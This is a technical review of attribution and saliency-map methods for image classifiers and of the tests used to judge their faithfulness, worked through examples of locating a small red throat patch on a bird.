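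Attention rollout uses the attention weights instead of derivatives. A simple plot of the last layer's attention would ignore the mixing of tokens in earlier layers. Rollout accounts for it by multiplying the layers together:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) · R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

Here A_L contains the attention weights of layer L, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each token's previous content forward. The class token's row in the final matrix gives a score for every patch.

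A small example shows how this can wash out a detail. Take a class token, a throat patch and a background patch, with the same attention weights in every layer:

| Attention from | To class token | To throat | To background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Throat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rollout gives the throat and the background scores of 0.3 and 0.1 after one layer, 0.43 and 0.21 after two, and 0.501 and 0.497 after twelve. The scores converge even though the class token attends three times as strongly to the throat as to the background in every layer. Real attention is less uniform than this, but Nishankar and colleagues also found that rollout's maps for a ViT were nearly flat.

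Averaging over heads makes a small feature even harder to locate. If one of twelve heads gives the throat patch a weight of 0.6 and the others give it zero, the average is only 0.05. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, therefore combine the layers separately for each head and keep only weights well above that head's average. This increases the contrast, but the map still has 14 by 14 scores.

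Rollout also never uses the class logit, so for a given image it produces the same map for the red-throated species as for the plain-throated one. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the decision, and rollout ignores the non-linear steps between attention layers.

Relevance propagation starts from the class logit and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. In a common version for CNNs, neuron j receives

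rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼθⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼθⱼₖ)] · rₖ

where aⱼ is its activation, θⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to neuron k in the next layer, rₖ is the relevance of that neuron, and ε is a small constant. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 8 receives 3 from the spot and 1 from the feathers. With ε = 0, the spot gets 6 and the feathers get 2. With ε = 1, they get 4.8 and 1.6, and the rest disappears.

The scores become large and unstable when opposing contributions nearly cancel. If the spot contributes 3 and the feathers −2, the total is only 1, and with ε = 0 the spot gets 24 and the feathers −16. Increasing ε limits this but also absorbs weak contributions, possibly including those of small features. Nielsen and colleagues add that for CNNs with ReLUs, this rule is a slightly modified version of multiplying each pixel by its derivative, so it probably shares some of the noise of gradient maps.

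Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies the attention weights by the contents of the tokens, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP, splits the relevance equally between them and uses a linear approximation for the softmax that produces the weights. Unlike rollout, it is specific to a class. The map usually has one score per token, although the calculation can continue back to the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformers in their comparison, because it has no rules for the kinds of attention used in the other six.

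Many newer transformers merge tokens from layer to layer, and their final grid is no finer than ResNet-50's. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S all finish with a 7 by 7 grid, and their Grad-CAM maps contain visible squares 32 pixels wide. The squares come from enlarging the grid, so they aren't features of the photograph or boundaries that the network has found. Swin's shifted attention windows don't explain them, because Nishankar and colleagues found the same squares or stronger ones in PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which don't use those windows. Grad-CAM++, which weights the channels differently, also produced them.

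### Choosing a method for a small feature

None of these methods can reliably locate a 10-pixel spot by itself, but a coarse map can narrow the area that a fine search has to cover. If Grad-CAM highlights the throat, researchers could run a 10-pixel occlusion window over an area of 64 by 64 pixels around it. With a step of 2 pixels, this takes 784 runs instead of the 11,664 needed for the whole photograph. The search would fail if the highlighted cell was responding to pixels outside that area, so it should also include a few areas that are dark on the map. If covering any single place in the area doesn't lower the logit, researchers could cover two places at once to check for redundancy.

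The table gives each method's native resolution for a 224-pixel photograph. Nishankar and colleagues reported the times, which are averages over their eight networks, except that they timed rollout and AttnLRP on one ViT. SmoothGrad appears faster than a single plain gradient even though it computes many gradients, so only large differences in time are informative.

| Method | Native resolution | Main limiting factor | Computation for one map | Time |
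|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 7 by 7 cells of 32 pixels | One score per cell, wide receptive fields | One run and one gradient | 27 ms |
| Occlusion | Spacing set by the step, blur by the window | Small windows miss redundant evidence, large ones blur it | One run per window position | 11,011 ms |
| LIME | One superpixel | Segmentation that ignores the classifier | One run per random selection | 1,488 ms |
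| RISE | Blocks of the random masks | Random variation between masks | Thousands of runs | 670 ms |
| Gradient saliency | 1 pixel | Noise, saturation | One run and one gradient | 32 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 1 pixel | Added noise can hide faint patterns | One gradient per noisy copy | 21 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 1 pixel | Choice of baseline | One gradient per step of the path | 480 ms |
| Attention rollout on a ViT | 14 by 14 patches of 16 pixels | Same map for every class, little contrast | One run | 41 ms |
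| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) on a ViT | Usually 14 by 14 patches | Needs rules for each type of layer | One run and one backward pass | 57 ms |

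## Are sharper maps more faithful?

The detail in a heatmap that traces every feather may come from the photograph instead of the network, so the map may be no better as evidence than a 7 by 7 grid of squares. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and making the maps again, and found that some very crisp maps hardly changed.

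### Crisp maps from random weights

The model randomisation test compares the map for a trained network with the map for a network of the same design with random weights. The cascading version randomises the last layer, makes a new map, then randomises the layer before it as well, and so on down to the first. If the map stays the same throughout, it can't be showing what the network learned. A second test compares the maps for a normally trained network and one trained on shuffled labels.

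*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the three measures of similarity between maps: Spearman's rank correlation, the structural similarity index, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation produces a saliency map by discarding negative derivatives as they pass back through the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it close to an edge detector, because its map looks much the same even when the whole network is random.

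Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by Grad-CAM's. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it to add fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse map, which depends on the network, but the added detail mostly traces the photograph. A red spot has a sharp outline, so Guided Grad-CAM would probably show it whenever Grad-CAM highlighted the throat, even if the network was responding to the beak.

Other methods neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. The textbook counts SmoothGrad as passing, although its map became a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise. When a method multiplied the derivatives by the pixel values, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, because the multiplication copies features of the photograph into the map even if the derivatives are random. In cases like these, Adebayo and colleagues found that judging the maps by eye and comparing the ranking of their scores could lead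 to different conclusions.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that passing the test proves little, because a map of fresh random noise would also pass. It also points out that cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their learned weights until late in the test. Suppose a middle layer has an activation of 10 at the throat and 1 at the breast. If the layers above are random, with weights of similar size everywhere, the throat's contributions will still be about ten times as large on average. Relevance propagation will then correctly highlight the throat both before and after randomisation.

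A method with little noise can therefore do worse on the randomisation test than a noisy one without being less faithful, so the test is a poor way to rank methods whose maps change to different degrees. This problem doesn't explain Guided Backpropagation's failure, because its map persists even after every layer is randomised.

### Finer grids for CNNs

A finer map needs information from the network that Grad-CAM's last layer doesn't give. LayerCAM takes it from earlier layers. As Eshghi and colleagues explain, it uses the positive derivatives at individual positions and doesn't average them over a channel:

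L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j))

In the last section, Grad-CAM gave the "red" channel a negative weight even at the throat, where its derivative was +3. LayerCAM would give it a weight of 3 there and zero elsewhere. After the first block of ResNet-50, the cells are also small enough that the red spot covers about six of them.

LayerCAM assumes that an activation in an early layer with a positive derivative is evidence for the class, although many classes share the same edges and textures. It also ignores evidence against the class. If two channels respond to the same edge and contribute +3 and −3 to the logit, the edge has no net effect, yet LayerCAM gives it a score of 3.

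Poly-CAM combines early and late layers, assuming that the late layers can identify the class and the early layers can supply the detail. If it combines them by multiplication, it has a milder version of Guided Grad-CAM's problem. The early activations come from learned filters, but they may not be the ones that made the late-layer cell respond.

Augmented Grad-CAM uses the same coarse layer but combines maps from altered copies of the photograph. Suppose the red spot occupies pixels 41 to 50 of a row, inside a cell that covers pixels 33 to 64. Shifting the photograph 14 pixels to the right leaves the spot in the same cell. A 15-pixel shift moves its edge into the next cell, and a 24-pixel shift moves all of it there. The shifts at which the score starts and stops moving between the cells would locate both edges of the spot. This adds information, which upsampling does not, because the network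 is run again on each copy.

The reasoning holds only if a cell responds just to the pixels beneath it and the network treats shifted copies of an image the same way. In ResNet-50, a last-layer cell responds to a much wider area, so the score would change gradually between cells and blur the estimate. Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher resolution can also amplify noise when a map is only weakly related to the class.

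### Finding the scale of the evidence

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, ask at what scale evidence appears as well as where. Their method, Blur IG, is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a heavily blurred photograph and sharpens it gradually. The score of pixel p is

BlurIG(p) = ∫ ∂F/∂L(p, s) · ∂L(p, s)/∂s ds, from s = ∞ to s = 0

where L(p, s) is the pixel's value after a blur of strength s and F is the probability of the class. Plotting the contributions at each strength separately shows when the network recognises the object.

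For a steel arch bridge, most of the increase in score occurred as the standard deviation of the blur, σ, fell from 6 to 3 pixels, whereas for a Maltese dog most of it occurred as σ fell from 3 to 0. The dogs filled about as much of their photographs as the bridges did, so the difference is probably due to the finer detail that distinguishes dog breeds.

For the bird, this could distinguish the red throat patch from fine barring in the same place. A round spot 10 pixels across keeps about 75% of the contrast at its centre when σ is 3, and 29% when σ is 6. Bars that repeat every 4 pixels keep 29% of their contrast when σ is 1 and almost none when σ is 3. If most of the throat's score accumulated before σ fell to 3, the network was using the red patch rather than fine barring.

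Blur IG relies on the assumption that blurring only removes features. Xu and colleagues base this on a theorem that Gaussian blur never strengthens the light and dark peaks in an image, whereas fading in from a noise image can create new ones. But smoothness may itself be evidence for another class. As photographs of lemons went from blurred to sharp, the label that most often came just before "lemon" was "ping-pong ball", so part of the final score may come from removing the evidence for a ping-pong ball.

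Blurring also changes little in the middle of a large uniform area, so Blur IG credits such areas mainly at their edges. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Blur IG favours shape and that ordinary integrated gradients favours colour.

Researchers compared attribution methods by measuring how well each map separated pixels inside a marked region from those outside. The regions were boxes around objects in ImageNet and outlines of lesions in photographs of the retina. One of the methods, XRAI, adds up integrated gradients over image segments.

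| Method | ImageNet objects | Retinal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 |

The coarser methods did better on objects and worse on lesions. However, Blur IG's lead on lesions is tiny and was measured on only 141 images. On a second measure, F1, integrated gradients with random baselines scored 0.344 and Blur IG scored 0.293.

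A single photograph gives more direct evidence about faithfulness. The network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container, while Blur IG highlighted the packaging label. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour, but without the label, as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's map.

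### DAVE and the stable part of the gradient

Pixel-level maps for ViTs often show the patch grid as well as noise. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove both. They write each layer as a multiplication by weights that depend on the input X, plus a constant:

F(X) = L(X)·X + B

The derivative then has two parts. One is L(X), the weights that the layer applied to this photograph. The other describes how those weights would change if the input changed. DAVE discards the second part because it can amplify tiny fluctuations. It then computes the first part for 50 copies of the photograph with added noise and rotations of up to 20 degrees, rotates the results back and averages them. Patterns from the patch grid land in different places and tend to cancel. Finally, DAVE multiplies the result by the pixel values.

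The discarded part may contain the effect of a small feature. Suppose a network gives the beak a weight of 0.8 when a red spot is present and 0.2 when it isn't, and the beak's content has a value of 5. The output is 4 with the spot and 1 without it. With the weights held fixed, all 4 points are attributed to the beak and none to the spot, although painting over the spot would lower the output by 3. Attention is similar, because the content of one token can change the weight given to others. Averaging over rotated copies doesn't restore the spot's missing attribution.

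Wróbel and colleagues tested how often the highest score fell in the right region of an ImageNet photograph. On DeiT-III, a ViT with a newer training recipe, DAVE reached 65.8%, compared with 53.8% for AttnLRP, the next best. On the original ViT, DAVE's lead was smaller, at 60.2% against 58.4%.

Another test measured the share of the total score inside the object's box. For the original ViT, a patch-level relevance map enlarged by interpolation scored 80.8% and DAVE scored 78.6%. For the other three networks, DAVE was ahead by 0.5 to 2.6 points. DAVE isn't trained on any of these scores, so the tests are independent of it. But a map can score well on them by covering the object, and it could do that without singling out a small feature such as the bird's throat.

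### An explainer trained on its own test

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network, AHA, to produce the maps. The training goal combines two common test scores, deletion and insertion. The deletion score is the average class probability as they hide regions of the image from most to least important, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as they add the regions to a blank image in the same order, so higher is better.

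Both scores depend on the order of the regions. A slight change in a region's importance usually leaves the order the same, so it provides no gradient for training. The researchers therefore use a soft ranking. Suppose two regions have importance values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the ideal values for first and second place are 1 and 0.5. The method converts the squared distances between the regions' values and the ideal values into shares of each place. With a typical setting (a temperature of 0.1, and leaving out the random noise used in training), the first region gets 82% of first place and 18% of second. A mask meant to hide only the top region then hides the first region by 82% and the second by 18%. Slight changes in importance now change the mask, and therefore the classifier's output.

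The masks use regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, because training on single pixels could teach AHA to exploit high-frequency weaknesses of the classifier. As a result, training doesn't test any detail finer than 8 pixels. The crisp outlines in AHA's maps must come in good part from its image encoder, a frozen DINOv3, which has learned about objects but not about this classifier. Training also penalises isolated peaks, including the kind that would mark a single small spot.

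For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, AHA reached a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. The best competing method, which tests subsets of tokens, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three steps of extra training on each test photograph improved AHA's scores to 0.121 and 0.649. These results are not an independent test of AHA, because it optimises the same scores. On ConvNeXt, its insertion score was still only 0.591 without the extra training and 0.608 with it, below Grad-CAM's 0.627, though its deletion scores were much better.

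Schinagl and colleagues ran other tests to address this. AHA scored slightly higher than the other methods on ROAD, which fills the hidden regions with noisy estimates from their surroundings. But ROAD also removes regions in order of importance, so it is only partly independent. Comparing the maps with object outlines is an independent test, and a slower method that optimises each map separately did better than AHA on it, with an overlap of 0.70 against 0.67.

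In their most useful test for small features, the researchers knew which feature the map should highlight. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and retrained the classifier until it recognised every sunglasses image that contained the circle. AHA had been trained on the old classifier, so its map at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over five refinement steps with the new classifier, the map moved towards the circle.

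The example shows what refinement can do, but also a weakness of AHA without it. Once trained, AHA produces a map from the photograph and the name of a class without running the classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights would leave the map for a given class unchanged, so AHA could pass the randomisation test only after new training or refinement.

### Searching for pixels that are enough

SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output. It keeps the pixels inside the mask and replaces the rest with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

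E‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + 2α

Here g is the output to preserve, x is the photograph, x̃ is its altered version, and α limits the mask's size. The average is over random crops, rotations, blurs and colour changes, which make it harder for the mask to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. These transformations may also suppress fine barring, as similar ones do in feature visualisation.

The SEAMS mask can leave out evidence that the network also used, as can the sufficient subsets of Carter and colleagues. In photographs with several strawberries or apples, SEAMS often marks only one or a few.

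Trędowicz and colleagues note that their masks can look like the output of an edge detector, so they ran a randomisation check. They randomised every layer at once, which avoids the objection about lower layers that keep their weights. They also compared masks from different random starts and from different networks:

| Masks compared | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained ViT, different starts | 0.62 | 0.84 |
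| Trained ViT and trained ConvNeXt | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Trained network and random network | 0.04 | 0.28 |

The masks depend on what the network learned. But masks from two trained networks correlate no more strongly than masks from a trained and a random network, so part of their agreement may come from the photograph alone.

Two tests compared SEAMS with other methods on two ViTs. The first removed pixels in order from least to most important and averaged the class probability. The second kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's estimates. Higher scores are better in both. LeGrad, which uses the gradients of attention maps, gives one score per patch.

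| Method | Least important removed first: ViT | DeiT-III | Only top 10% kept: ViT | DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 63.4 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 46.1 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

A finer map does not guarantee a better score. SmoothGrad assigns a value to every pixel but does worse than patch-level LeGrad in all four columns. LeGrad also does slightly better than DAVE in one column, although Wróbel and colleagues found that DAVE did better on the same network in their own version of the test.

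SEAMS has an advantage here because both tests score a map by how well it preserves the output, which is what SEAMS optimises, although the tests fill in missing pixels differently than SEAMS does. In a trial on 100 images, its score on the 10% test fell from 79.6 after 50 steps to 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer optimisation shrinks the mask, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps. The 500-step version took 49 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DAVE.

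### Fine distinction without a finer grid

All these methods try to improve location. Finer-CAM changes the question instead. According to Eshghi and colleagues, it explains why the score of one class is higher than that of a similar class. In its simplest form, it replaces the logit of the red-throated species with the difference between two logits:

y_red − y_plain

For ResNet-50, this amounts to subtracting one class activation map from the other before applying the ReLU. Suppose the beak and the spot fall in the same cell:

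| Evidence | Red-throated species | Plain-throated species | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak (throat cell) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red spot (throat cell) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Feathers (breast cell) | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The ordinary map for the red-throated species gives the throat cell 6 and the breast cell 7, so the breast looks more important. The difference map gives the throat 3 and the breast 0 because the evidence shared by the two species cancels out. The cells are the same size in both maps. The difference map also includes the point that the spot subtracts from the plain-throated species' score, which the ordinary map leaves out.

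Finer-CAM is therefore useful for small features, although the subtraction doesn't change the resolution. Eshghi and colleagues nevertheless classify it as a high-resolution method. If the spot's colour and outline both lie in one cell, the map still can't show which of them made the difference. The map also depends on the choice of rival, and if the rival were a pelican, almost the whole bird would light up. The same subtraction works with other attribution methods. For example, researchers could slide a 10-pixel occlusion window over the throat and record the difference between the two logits.

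### Networks that contain their own explanation

Another approach is to build a network whose output is a sum of contributions from parts of the image. BagNet does this with small patches, at a cost of about five points of top-5 accuracy compared with ResNet-50. B-cos networks do it by changing how each unit combines its inputs. For an input vector x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

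‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 times its length, while one with a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09 times its length. To produce a large output, the network has to learn weights that resemble the patterns it responds to. For each photograph, all the layers together act as a single set of weights, and multiplying these weights by the pixel values gives a map whose values add up to the logit. Fine-tuning an existing network into a B-cos network takes much less computation than training one from scratch.

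In Wróbel and colleagues' test, the built-in maps of a B-cos ViT had their highest score in the right region 79.7% of the time, much more often than any map for an ordinary ViT. Adding convolutional layers at the input raised this to 87.7%. Applying DAVE to the B-cos ViT without these layers instead raised it to 84.0%, and increased the share of the score inside the object's box from 69.4% to 78.6%.

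Here, the better-looking map isn't necessarily more faithful. The built-in map is an exact breakdown of the logit for that photograph, while DAVE averages over altered copies. Some of the background scores that DAVE removes may be noise that cancels out in the sum, but others may be evidence the network used. Even an exact breakdown doesn't show what would happen without the red spot, because the weights depend on the photograph. As in the beak example, the spot could affect the logit by changing the weights on other parts of the image.

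SAP-ViT applies the idea of a sum to the patches of a ViT. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, leave the class token out of the final step and compute the logit for class c as

y_c = b_c + Σᵢ αᵢ · (W_c · eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the final token at patch i, αᵢ is its share of the total weight, and W_c and b_c belong to the class. A penalty encourages the network to put most of the weight on a few patches.

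This did not measurably reduce accuracy on four sets of medical images. SAP-ViT beat an ordinary ViT on all four, for example by 99.3% to 97.3% on brain scans and by 87.8% to 78.0% on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound set has only 780 images, and the ordinary ViT's accuracy varied by several points between runs. The design might still reduce accuracy on ImageNet, where a decision may need evidence from many patches.

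The sum is exact for the final tokens, but attention has already mixed content from elsewhere in the image into them. To link the tokens back to the image, Zhang and colleagues train another network to estimate the context in each final token, then look for input patches that resemble the estimate. They describe the result as an approximate association, not a causal one.

Even the association is open to doubt, because part of the training pushes the estimate for each token towards the input patch at the same position. If this succeeded completely, the map would mark patches that resemble that one, whether or not they had contributed. The final map also uses only the weights αᵢ, so like attention rollout it is the same for every class, although the terms of the sum can differ.

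SAP-ViT's maps had the largest average gap between insertion and deletion scores, 0.216 compared with 0.143 for LIME, the next best. But LIME and the other standard methods explained the ordinary ViT, so some of SAP-ViT's lead may reflect a difference between the networks. On chest X-rays of pneumonia, LIME did better, with 0.248 against 0.130. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signs of pneumonia are more spread out, and that a network trained to concentrate on a few patches may leave out some of those signs.

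## How far do the tests of explanations depend on resolution?

Many of the results in the last section came from tests that remove parts of a photograph and run the network on what remains. The test's designer must choose how large the removed parts are and what fills the gaps. Other tests compare the attribution map with a region that someone has chosen and marked. Any of these choices can favour coarse maps or fine ones, regardless of which are more faithful.

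### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the deletion and insertion scores that AHA's training combines. For a photograph divided into N regions, they are

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(photograph without its top k regions)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(blank image with the top k regions added)

where f is the probability of the class and k runs from 1 to N. As before, low deletion scores and high insertion scores are better.

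Suppose the bird photograph has four regions, and the probability of the red-throated species is the sum of what the visible ones contribute: 0.5 for the red spot, 0.25 for the beak, 0.15 for the feathers and nothing for the sky. Two maps that disagree only about the first two places would score as follows:

| Order of importance in the map | Probability as regions disappear | Deletion | Probability as regions appear | Insertion |
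|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, beak, feathers, sky | 0.40, 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Beak, spot, feathers, sky | 0.65, 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70 |

The first map does better on both scores, entirely because of the first step. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first pixels to change largely determine both scores in practice.

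The size of the pieces can reverse the result. Suppose the photograph consists of a throat and a breast, each made up of four small squares, and that only the spot matters. The spot fills one throat square, and the probability is 0.9 while it is visible and 0.1 once it is gone. A fine but noisy map gives the spot's square a score of 8, the other throat squares 0 and every breast square 3. A coarse map gives every throat square 5 and every breast square 4. Their deletion scores depend on what the test removes at each step:

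| Removed at each step | Fine map | Coarse map |
|---|---|---|
| One small square | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The whole throat or the whole breast | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With small squares, the test removes the spot first when it follows the fine map. The coarse map gives all four throat squares the same score, so the test may remove the spot first, second, third or fourth, and the average result is 0.25. With large regions, the test ranks each region by its mean score. Noise in the fine map gives the breast a mean of 3 and the throat a mean of 2, so the test removes the breast first and the coarse map does better.

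Deletion and insertion also seem to favour different levels of detail. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents a method that scores the cells of a grid, tried several grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It reports that deletion scores improved as the map got sharper, while insertion scores improved with a coarser grid. Insertion starts from a blank image, so a spread-out map helps by adding secondary evidence early.

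The ImageNet results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) show a similar pattern:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE, XRAI and LIME, which work with blocks or segments, rank worst on deletion but do well on insertion. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients, which score single pixels, do well on deletion but poorly on insertion. Insertion scores vary about as much between photographs as between the best and worst methods, so their exact order means little.

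Insertion can even rank a sensible method below random maps. In *Look at the Variance!*, random maps scored 0.12 to 0.23 on insertion, depending on the network, while occlusion scored only 0.12 to 0.15. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one region from an otherwise intact photograph, which reveals little about which regions would be enough by themselves. Both 2021–22 method papers favour deletion because it stays closer to the original photograph. That preference may be right, but both papers also propose competitors to RISE, which scores highest on insertion.

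### What fills the gap

Petsiuk and colleagues considered several ways to remove pixels, including replacing them with a constant colour and blurring them. A constant background can introduce false evidence. If the first region added to a grey canvas is oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a heavily blurred photograph. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

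The fill colour can decide which map wins. Suppose a bird has a black eye stripe as well as the red spot. The probability is 0.9 with both, 0.4 without the stripe, 0.6 without the spot and 0.1 without either. One map ranks the stripe first and the other ranks the spot first. If the test removes only these two features, the deletion scores are:

| Ranked first | Grey fill | Black fill |
|---|---|---|
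| Eye stripe | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Red spot | 0.35 | 0.60 |

With grey fill, the stripe map correctly scores better than the spot map. Black fill leaves the stripe unchanged, so the spot map scores better. Blurring causes a similar problem with larger features. As in the Blur IG example, it can erase fine barring but leave most of the red spot's contrast.

These examples are constructed, but Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) report in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that real test results are highly sensitive to how pixels are replaced and the order in which they are removed. A method that does well when the most important pixels are removed first may do badly when the least important are removed first.

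### Retraining the network

A network may fail on a photograph with missing pixels because it has never seen such images, even if those pixels were unimportant. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) makes this objection to deletion and insertion. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on the altered ones reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar.

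Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels. A larger loss counts in the map's favour.

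Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information. They removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone.

On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the photograph did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

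ROAR isn't well suited to small features. Its lowest setting removes 5,018 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph, about fifty times the area of the red spot. This removes the whole spot whether a map ranks its pixels first or just inside the top 10%, so the test can't distinguish the two maps. ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one the map explains. If the spot is missing from every training photograph, the new network may learn to use a wing bar and lose no accuracy, so a correct map would look useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network and the problem of redundant features, which they hoped to detect from a sudden fall in accuracy once more pixels were removed.

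### What ROAD corrects

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, the same kind of leakage that weakened Carter and colleagues' retraining results. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but the hole still shows which side it was on. The retrained network therefore stays accurate, and the map gets a bad ROAR score.

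They separate this effect from the one the test should measure:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here I is shared information, C is the class, x′ is the altered photograph and M is the mask, which records the removed pixels. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels when the mask is already known. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone, and the third can cancel the second. If a constant colour that occurs nowhere else fills the removed pixels, anyone can read the mask from the altered photograph, so the third term is zero and the leakage counts in full.

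ROAD (remove and debias) fills the gaps with noisy estimates, which makes the mask harder to detect. Rong and colleagues found that rankings then depended less on the order of removal and that retraining made little difference. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

If the mask covers the whole red spot, ROAD estimates the missing pixels from the plain throat feathers around the spot, which is almost exactly the intervention we want. But if a speckled pixel-level map removes only every second pixel of the spot, ROAD estimates the missing pixels partly from the red ones that remain, so the spot is still visible. ROAD can therefore penalise a speckled map even when it marks the right place.

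The gain in consistency may also be limited. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that ROAD did no better than simple baselines when the comparison included more varied networks and datasets. Rankings differed widely between networks, datasets and tests, but changed little between stages of one network's training.

### Why blurring a map can raise its score

ROAR and ROAD both seem to favour smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated the bias with masks that contain no information about any network. They removed part of each photograph in a dataset of 200 bird species, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the network:

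| Share removed | Accuracy: scattered pixels | Accuracy: one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A random rectangle scores far higher on ROAR as an explanation than random pixels do. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can remove the entire object being classified, such as a bird.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps with a standard deviation of one pixel, or replaced each attribution score with the highest in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They repeated this for nine kinds of map on three datasets at three levels of removal. The test score improved in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the filter and the test. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps changed little and gave inconclusive results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive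 Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing a fine map raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

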